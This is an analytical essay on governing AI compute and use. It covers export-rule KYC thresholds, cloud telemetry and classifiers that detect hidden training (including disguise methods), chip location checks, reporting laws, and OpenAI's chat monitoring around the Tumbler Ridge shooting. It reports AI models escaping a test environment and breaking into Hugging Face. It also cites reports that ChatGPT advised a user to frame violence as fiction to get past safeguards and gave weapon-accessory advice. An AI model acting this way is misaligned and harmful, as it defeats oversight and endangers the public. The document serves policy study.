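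The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export law to skip the usual notice and consultation. According to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule also makes claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies, and the law firm Morrison Foerster considers these claims contestable. Companies that relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014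 have good reason to worry about them.

These complaints concern procedure and fairness to business, and the rule has little effect on ordinary people's privacy. But the procedure still matters for liberty. If officials can change within three days who has to check whom, and hear objections afterwards, they could use the same power to lower the threshold.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach a total of 12 million. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, they would cost about $24 million. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost around $13 million a year.

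| Customer | Approximate TPP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gamer with one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card | 5,300 | 0.04% |
| Student renting one H100 | 15,800 | 0.13% |
| Laboratory with 16 H100s | 253,000 | 2.1% |
| Company with 760 H100s | 12 million | 100% |

A private person will not reach the limit by accident. A start-up with investors or a university's shared cluster might, but the rule applies to them only if they serve or belong to a company from a listed country.

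The new limit is low compared with one in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and the new rule formally cancels. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), an exception in that rule for low amounts of compute let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new limit. The old limit applied to chips delivered in a year and the new one applies to computing power available to rent, but the lower figure suggests that officials have become more cautious.

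Patient customers can also evade the limit. It applies to computing power at any one moment, not total use, so a company that stays just below it can run its chips indefinitely and could reach the EU's training threshold in a year or so. A customer could also rent 11 million TPP at each of ten unlinked sites, or almost 7,000 H100s in total. It couldn't easily train one large model across them, but it could run finished models or many small experiments.

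### Banks and data centres compared

| | US banks | Egan and Heim proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | Nearly every household and business | Initially a few developers | Large customers of data centres, if linked to listed countries |
| Size that triggers a check or report | Any account; cash above $10,000 | Training on the scale of GPT-4, about $50 million | About 760 H100s, worth $24 million |
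| Main output | 4.6 million suspicious activity reports a year | Records, and reports on high-risk customers | Licence applications and ownership checks |
| Easiest evasion | Shell companies and split payments | Several providers, one after another | A front company outside the listed countries |

Banking and computing differ most in the number of customers. A bank relies on software to guess which of several million accounts deserve attention, while a data-centre operator selling one customer $13 million of computing a year can send someone to meet them. The amounts are also larger in computing, where the chips at the November rule's limit cost about 2,400 times the $10,000 that triggers a cash report. A company wrongly flagged at this level loses time and pays legal fees, which is far less serious than a family losing its only bank account.

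Front companies are the weak point of know-your-customer rules in both banking and computing. FinCEN has struggled for years with shell companies that hide their real owners. Congress ordered a registry of owners, and collection began in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which made up the great majority of those covered. A cloud company therefore can't rely on the registry to verify who owns an American customer.

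The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, suggests that even very large chip purchases can be hard to trace. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and that US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, about a thousand times the yearly rent of a cluster at the new limit.

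The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to it the next month. Investigators have not proved the diversion, and renting to Chinese companies was not itself a violation under the old advice. Still, the case shows that a customer's size helps investigators only in part. A $12 billion customer can't hide that it exists, and officials had a name, a seller and buildings to inspect. But it took years to establish who stood behind the company and where its chips had gone, which KYC is supposed to establish at the start. Devices that report a chip's location might help with tracing the chips.

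A different US rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) in January 2026, leaves that question to the buyer. It allows case-by-case licences for sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. One condition is that the recipient use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. American regulators inspect banks that fail at KYC, but they do not inspect data centres in China, where the government may be among the parties that want access.

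Compute KYC could also lead to de-risking. Civil fines for export violations can reach twice the value of the transaction, and an operator is liable under the knowledge standard for not asking enough. A data centre in Malaysia may decide that a Chinese game studio renting 20 chips isn't worth the trouble, even though the studio is far below the limit. Regulators could reduce this by stating which checks are sufficient and by setting a much lower threshold below which customers need no checks.

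### Identity checks for access to AI models

AI developers have begun to check customers' identities voluntarily. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a "verified organization" status for developers who wanted to use its most advanced models through its programming interface. Someone in the organisation had to submit a government identity document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 OpenAI added Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models for work that the safeguards might otherwise block. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused companies that are more than half owned by entities from countries it doesn't serve, including China.

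This kind of check is closer to banking than to the November rule, because accounts are cheap and anyone might want one. The evasion is similar too. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so that they could train their own models on the answers. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. Anthropic found the network by looking for coordinated patterns across accounts. Document checks would have made each account more expensive to create, but an organisation that can arrange 24,000 accounts can probably also buy or borrow identities.

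For honest users, the main drawback is that a verified name makes everything else in the account more revealing. A government that obtains a chat from an anonymous account still has to work out who wrote it. Copies of identity documents also attract thieves. Discord, a messaging service, disclosed in October 2025 that hackers had gained access to ID images of about 70,000 users through an outside contractor. The users had submitted these images mostly to prove their age.

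Tiered access reduces these problems. If a developer asks for identity documents only before unlocking advanced help with hacking or biology, people can discuss a medical worry or a divorce without being verified. A developer could reduce the exposure further by having a separate company check the document, confirm that the person is real and not already banned, and delete the copy. The developer would then know that a user was a verified security researcher without holding a copy of the passport, and officials who wanted the name would have to make a second demand to the checking company, which might no longer have it. But investigators would also lose the name when they had a good reason to want it, so the checking company might have to keep a minimal record for a fixed period.

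## What compute monitoring can and cannot detect

Identity checks show who is renting a cluster of chips but not what the customer is using it for, and many compute rules depend on knowing both. Without opening a customer's files, cloud companies can estimate the size of a large training run, often to within a factor of two, and can usually tell whether the customer is training a model or running one. They cannot tell what the model will be able to do, and each year it takes a smaller run to produce the same ability.

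### What a cloud company can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and on interviews with six providers about the data they hold.

| Kind of record | Examples | Do companies collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, IP address | Yes | Often |
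| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by accepting slower work |
| Chip measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some companies do | Partly, by accepting slower work |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Companies usually can't inspect it |

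Billing records are the hardest to falsify, because customers have to request every chip they use. Network records show which chips exchange data, and chips that do are probably working on the same job. If tens of thousands of chips work at a steady pace for weeks, exchange data constantly and send almost nothing to the internet, the customer is very likely training a large model.

Heim and colleagues suggest that large customers declare what they are doing, that software compare the declaration with these measurements, and that staff look into any mismatch. Only customers with enough chips to train a frontier model would have to take part.

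### Estimating the size of a training run

The simplest estimate of compute used multiplies the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed they achieve (utilisation), and the time in seconds. The European Commission (2025) includes a hardware-based method of this kind in its guidelines for developers.

Suppose a customer rents 4,000 H100s for 90 days and achieves 40 percent utilisation. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds:

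4,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This run would be just over the EU's threshold of 10^25. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $17 million.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers to know from outside. At 30 percent, the same run would total 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold, and at 50 percent it would total 1.5 × 10^25. The cloud company could establish only an upper limit from the bill alone, about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate also depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that Nvidia's older A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second but 624 trillion 8-bit ones.

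EU law requires the developer to provide the estimate because the developer knows both numbers. The estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, so a company that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have passed the threshold.

Power draw is a poor substitute for these records. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured how much energy A100 GPUs use for different kinds of work and calculated how much computing a dishonest operator could hide behind a plausible meter reading. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. Letting inspectors rerun the declared work under observed conditions, along with other restrictions, could cut that to about 6 percent.

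### Telling training from running a model

During training, chips process a batch of data, calculate how to correct the model's errors, and then update the model. The second step takes about twice as much computing as the first. Running a finished model requires only the first step. In a large training cluster, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Running a model for users doesn't produce this rhythm because their requests arrive irregularly.

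Older classifiers identified the kind of AI work running on a research cluster with about 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that a 5 percent error rate might still be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that detects training from nine routine measurements, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip. It was 98.2 percent accurate and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of work that was not training. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and improving the classifier. Against new disguises by someone who knew the classifier's design, detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent. It stayed above 99 percent for disguised training on several chips at once, which is more relevant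 because training a frontier model takes many chips. But the largest machines they tested had eight chips, and an operator who controls the software could report false readings.

A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The methods they tested for disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector using only examples of the work the operator had declared. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second intervals that contained hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If each of 4,000 chips had its own detector with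 that error rate, inspectors would get about 450 false alarms an hour, so they would need to combine the readings.

A single power meter for a whole building might be enough to detect AI training. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a detector caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. With the best disguise, training escaped detection over a full day in 13 percent of runs, and in small-scale tests it needed roughly two to four times as much computing. The power data came from a simulation, so the test still needs to be repeated in a real data centre.

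Even a good classifier produces many false suspects in a large population. If ten of 10,000 customers were secretly training models, a classifier with a 3.06 percent error rate would wrongly flag about 306 customers and correctly flag at most ten. If the cloud company first used its billing records to narrow the search to the 50 largest customers, it would expect one or two false suspects. A high size threshold therefore makes the classifier more useful and protects small customers' privacy.

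None of these classifiers reads code or data, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover a model's design and even reconstruct users' text. A very detailed power recording could therefore reveal content. The building-level detector needs only two power readings a second, while Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million. A law could cap the sampling rate so that inspectors collect no more detail than they need.

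### What developers have to report

Laws on large developers mostly rely on the developers' own reports. None of the laws below requires a cloud company to read its customers' work.

| Law | Who has to report | What they report or publish | What routine reports leave out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, technical documents, serious incidents | Users' prompts and the full training data | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
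| US executive order of 2023 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for biological models) and owners of very large clusters | Training plans, model security, safety tests, location of clusters | Users' prompts and the full training data | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties limited to those with revenue over $500 million | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, serious incidents | Prompts, training data and trade secrets | In force since January 2026 |
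| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | Prompts, training data and trade secrets | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU goes furthest. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The office can therefore look well beyond a compute total when it investigates. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the office's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had counted above the threshold by mid-2025.

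A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP can contest the stricter duties by showing that the model lacks the capabilities those duties target, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of that compute, so a company could make a model much more dangerous without reaching the limit.

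The US order required less public disclosure, but it would have given the government a list of hardware. Owners had to report the location of any cluster that had a fast internal network and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, so the list would have been short, and it would have contained nothing about individuals. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule.

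California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that, according to Lu, would have required testing and extra checks for models above a compute threshold. The law that followed mainly requires disclosure. It requires reports on new models only above 10^26 FLOP, and according to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less compute than that.

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, one of the most serious incidents of the year. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Officials with a complete set of compute reports could have known that the models existed, but they would have needed an incident report or access to OpenAI's records to learn about the break-in.

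### Checks built into chips

Three kinds of hardware check could reduce the need to trust a developer's or operator's reports: location checks, signed usage records and confidential computing.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A server in a known place sends the message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out Shanghai. A slow answer proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays.

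CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) recommends this method, combined with physical inspections, over the alternatives it compared. It concludes that the system would give investigators useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost, but that its significant shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET considers it indisputable that smugglers are diverting AI chips to China, though nobody knows how many.

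The Chip Security Act would require a check of this kind on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026) points out that the department could choose "periodic" audits instead of electronic checks, and that an owner who knows the audit date can move chips beforehand.

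The bill is not yet law. Its supporters want Congress to include it in the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected in December. In *Chip Security*, Huizenga (2026) proposed an amendment to the House version that starts with an official assessment of which mechanisms would work. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip-export measures that committee members want in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

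The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026). Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account, but its later conduct supports him. The company announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of its chips for government audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

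Signed usage records are less ready. A meter in the chip would count clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and the chip would sign the total so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such meters could support compute accounting. But according to Kimpson and colleagues, such methods require tamper-resistant readings and trustworthy monitoring firmware, neither of which exists yet.

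Confidential computing, which uses isolated hardware to keep data secret from the cloud company, is already on sale. The same hardware could let a customer prove one fact about its work, such as that it ran a required safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had fully validated this use in commercial data centres. Such proofs would put structured transparency into practice, which makes this the most attractive of the three methods for a liberal democracy.

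### The backdoor objection

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building backdoors or remote off-switches into chips would help hackers and hostile governments. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in one of its chips. A flaw in a common AI chip could affect hospitals, banks and power companies at once. Foreign customers might also buy from a competitor if they thought the US government could control their hardware.

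Supporters of location checks reply that a chip can answer a timed message without giving anyone access to its data or the power to switch it off. This is a good reply to the strongest version of the objection, but the software can still contain mistakes, and a thief who copied the secret key could make a smuggled chip appear to be somewhere else. CSET suggests that a certified third party operate the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Independent engineers should also be able to inspect the code, and the law should forbid using the mechanism to disable chips or read data. Otherwise, a later government could order a software update that let the location check disable chips.

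The same objection applies to rules about what a model can do. Lu warns that judging an encrypted model could force a cloud company to build a way to decrypt its customers' work. Anyone who broke into that system could read the work too.

### What the records miss

Splitting a training run between several buildings does not hide it if the buildings are large. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked two large, well-publicised data centres, in Wisconsin and Georgia, to train models as one system. Many small sites would be harder to notice, but slow connections between them limit what they can train together. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect finished training a ten-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold.

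Running a model can also produce new abilities. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem and developers train it on the successful ones, so much of the computing looks like ordinary use. Developers also run existing models to produce training data for new ones. The EU counts that computing towards the training total, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, although a classifier would probably label it as running a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and running models may stop being a reliable basis for rules as the two become more alike. A cloud company can still measure the total computing a customer uses, but a high total might only mean the customer has a popular product.

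Chips already sold are another gap. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had sold about four million chips of the H100's generation, a thousand times the 4,000 in the earlier example. The Chip Security Act's requirement, as the committee passed it, applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so a chip already overseas could stay outside the system until it changed hands. The gap should shrink as owners replace old hardware, but that will take years.

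A government can hide a data centre even more easily than a company can, since it controls the building permits, the electricity supplier and the inspectors. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the 4,000-chip cluster would draw under six megawatts. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 34 percent utilisation would need about 38,000 H100s and 53 megawatts. Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 chips, which would need 84 megawatts. All of these are below the 100 megawatts at which Epoch AI's satellite surveys become more reliable. A secret run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would need over 500 megawatts and be much harder to conceal.

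Secret facilities are a problem at home too. The EU AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so the reports it requires omit the systems a government is most likely to use for surveillance. Citizens would need a separate oversight body with access to those facilities.

### How fast a threshold would have to fall

Scher and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level each year. A threshold that keeps catching models as capable as one that takes 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would then have to fall to 10^25 / 3^t FLOP t years later.

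Renting compute also gets cheaper. If the price per operation falls by roughly a quarter each year, the cost of reaching the same ability falls to about a quarter of the previous year's, because it takes a third of the compute at three-quarters of the price. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million today, compared with $52 million at the early-2024 prices Sastry and colleagues listed.

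| Year | Threshold for the same ability | Rental cost | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | A well-funded AI company |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $3.5 million | A start-up with investors |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $880,000 | A small firm or a university |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^23 | $220,000 | A small laboratory |
| 2030 | 1.2 × 10^23 | $55,000 | A few people who pool their savings |
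| 2031 | 4.1 × 10^22 | $14,000 | A determined individual |
| 2032 | 1.4 × 10^22 | $3,400 | A hobbyist |

On these assumptions, the threshold would reach small firms in about two years and individuals in about five. The dates depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. An individual could afford the run in 2033 if the necessary compute only halved each year, or in 2029 if it fell to a tenth each year. For an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP in 2026, the central assumptions imply that a firm with $1 million to spend could afford the run in mid-2030 and an individual with $14,000 could afford it in 2033.

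These costs are for the final training run only. The dates may be too early, because a developer also needs data, skilled staff and money for failed experiments, and because some algorithmic improvements may help large runs more than small ones. They may be too late for someone who starts from an open-weight model or copies an existing model's abilities, because they can skip most of the training.

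The European Commission can change its threshold, but lowering it on this schedule would gradually extend a rule for large companies to students, hobbyists and small businesses. By 2031, a cloud company would have to examine every customer who spent $14,000 on AI computing, and its classifier would wrongly flag far more of them. If the Commission kept the threshold at 10^25, it could still get the early warning that Sastry and colleagues expect from monitoring the largest developers. On the table's assumptions, it would then have about two years before small firms could train an equally capable model. Any defences it wanted by then would have to work without monitoring those firms.

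## What logging AI use can and cannot catch

Compute records can't show that somebody is asking a finished model how to attack a school. The company that runs the model has the conversation, and the largest AI companies search their users' chats for signs of violence, fraud and hacking. These searches have exposed some serious misuse. They also led OpenAI staff to read a user's chats eight months before she carried out a deadly attack on a Canadian school, but the company did not tell the police.

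### From a message to a police referral

When someone writes to ChatGPT, OpenAI normally stores the message and the reply under the user's account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what can happen next:

1. Detection. Software scans what users write and do. It includes classifiers (models trained to recognise one kind of content), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material.
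2. Human review. Trained staff read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, act on it or ask for a closer look.
3. Ban. OpenAI closes the account, may close the same person's other accounts, and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
4. Investigation. In a small number of cases, staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria, sometimes with help from mental-health and behavioural experts.
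5. Referral. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user need not have named a target, a method or a time.

A message can look harmless on its own but worrying alongside a month of others. OpenAI therefore has a model write short safety summaries that carry warning signs from one chat into later ones. The company keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. But it is now creating records about some users, in addition to storing what they wrote.

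*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat without human review when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

### How long companies keep chats

Staff can only review records the company still has. The retention periods below come from policies the three companies had published by late 2025 and may have changed since.

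| Service | Standard period | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Chats that OpenAI needs for legal or security reasons |
| Claude | Five years if the user allows training on the chats, otherwise 30 days | Two years for chats flagged as violations, seven for the safety scores attached to them |
| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user picks another setting | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

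Companies can quickly change how long they keep chats. Until August 2025, Anthropic normally kept consumer chats for 30 days. It then introduced a five-year period for users who let it train models on their chats.

Business customers often get stronger privacy terms. For developers who use the models through a programming interface, providers typically delete logs within about 30 days. Some approved customers get "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps no ordinary log of prompts and answers. This protects a hospital's patients and a law firm's clients, but it also means that investigators will find little if an approved customer misuses the model.

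Participants in the discussion Abdalla reports acknowledged that companies have to trade privacy against safety when they set these retention periods. Keeping flagged chats longer seems a sensible compromise, since it preserves the evidence most likely to matter while the rest is deleted sooner. But it becomes less sensible the more flags are wrong, because innocent people's flagged chats are kept just as long.

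### The Tumbler Ridge killings

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the chats and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026). Mother Jones (2026) reports that company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not report the case to anyone.

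On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and a teacher before killing herself. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that around two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. In its first public statement, reported by CP24 (2026), it confirmed that staff had considered a referral in 2025. Once the police had named the killer, the company discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, which its system for detecting returning banned users had missed.

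On 26 February OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that if the company discovered the June 2025 account now, it would refer it to the police. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the software's thresholds. She also wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts and made its referral criteria more flexible "several months ago", which would have been before the shooting. She did not mention re-examining accounts banned under the old criteria. If OpenAI had reviewed its recent bans for violence when it changed the criteria, it might have found Van Rootselaar's account.

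Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

Seven victims' families sued OpenAI in April, and thirty more people who were at the school sued on 2 September. The new complaints allege that the company's public-relations and policy side, under Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision.

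British Columbia's government, which had announced in July that it would sue too, said on 21 September that it had filed the lawsuit in a federal court in San Francisco. The province argues that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). OpenAI had refused the province's request for the chats. OpenAI wants the earlier cases tried in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are, while the province says it sued in California because the company decided there not to call. No court has tested any of these allegations.

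The public still doesn't know exactly what the chats contained. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to present violent scenarios as fiction to get past its safeguards, but the magazine did not describe its sources (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). Another media report in November alleged that ChatGPT had also told her how to assemble and use 3D-printed weapon accessories (Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, 2026).

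It is uncertain whether a call would have stopped her. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that the police already knew about her mental-health crises and about guns in the home. I think it is at least as plausible that another warning would have made a difference as that it would have changed nothing, because combining OpenAI's chats with what the police knew would have made a stronger case for acting than either had alone.

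The ban also moved her from an account that OpenAI's reviewers knew about to one they didn't, which may have made things worse in that respect.

### What the referral figure leaves out

OpenAI now refers many more cases to law enforcement, or at least it has begun to say how many. On 30 October 2026 it disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots.

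*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not disclose the countries or agencies involved, the number of threats against specific people, or the number of arrests and charges. OpenAI also gave no figure for an earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge.

OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim about violent plots. One concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he meant to kill his young son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators the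 man's questions without ChatGPT's answers.

If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But 54 days before 13 August is 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began, and the case is not evidence about the 200. The lawyer's complaint is also fair, because whether a man was planning a murder or being led through a dark fantasy may depend on what the chatbot wrote back.

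OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats ChatGPT ends. A count of wrong referrals would be more useful than any of these, but OpenAI could only produce it if the police told it what they found.

### The base-rate problem

Two hundred referrals a quarter is about one for every six million of the service's 1.2 billion weekly users. It makes sense for the number to be small because planned attacks are so rare that even very accurate software will mostly flag innocent people.

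Suppose that 1,000 of the 1.2 billion users are planning a serious attack, and that the software flags 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. These rates are invented and rather generous to the software.

- Planners flagged: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- Innocent people flagged: 0.001 × 1.2 billion ≈ 1.2 million

About one flag in 1,260 would be right. Catching every planner would hardly help, because it would add only 50 correct flags and leave the 1.2 million false ones. For half the flags to be right, the software could wrongly flag only 950 of the 1.2 billion people, or about 8 in 10 million. It would have to cut false alarms by a factor of about 1,260.

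If the 0.1 percent applies to each month, and errors in different months are independent, the software would wrongly flag about 14 million people at least once in a year.

This is why companies review flags in stages. Suppose a slower, more careful model rereads every flagged chat, keeping 95 percent of the real cases and clearing 99 percent of the innocent people. Human reviewers then check what is left, keeping 90 percent of the real cases and clearing 98 percent of the innocent people.

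| After this stage | Planners still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First software filter | 950 | 1,200,000 | 0.08% |
| Second model | 903 | 12,000 | 7% |
| Human review | 812 | 240 | 77% |

At 20 minutes a case, the human reviewers would need about 4,300 hours, or roughly two people's work for a year. Without the second model, they would need about 400,000 hours, or 200 people. Each stage also misses some real cases, and together they miss 188 of the 1,000 planners.

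The arithmetic assumes that errors at each stage are independent, which I doubt. A novelist who writes a convincing school shooting may fool the filter, the second model and the reviewer for the same reason. If reviewers cleared only 80 percent of the innocent people who reached them, 2,400 would still be referred, and only a quarter of the referrals would be right. The process can also miss real threats. Van Rootselaar's case passed the stages that are meant to be hard, but the company did not make the referral.

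Software does much better when it has something exact to look for. OpenAI made more than 100,000 reports of child abuse material in half a year, compared with 200-odd police referrals in a quarter. This is partly because hash-matching can identify a known illegal image almost with certainty, while there is no equivalent match for an intention to kill. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes another tool for detecting child abuse material, which the company released in November 2026.

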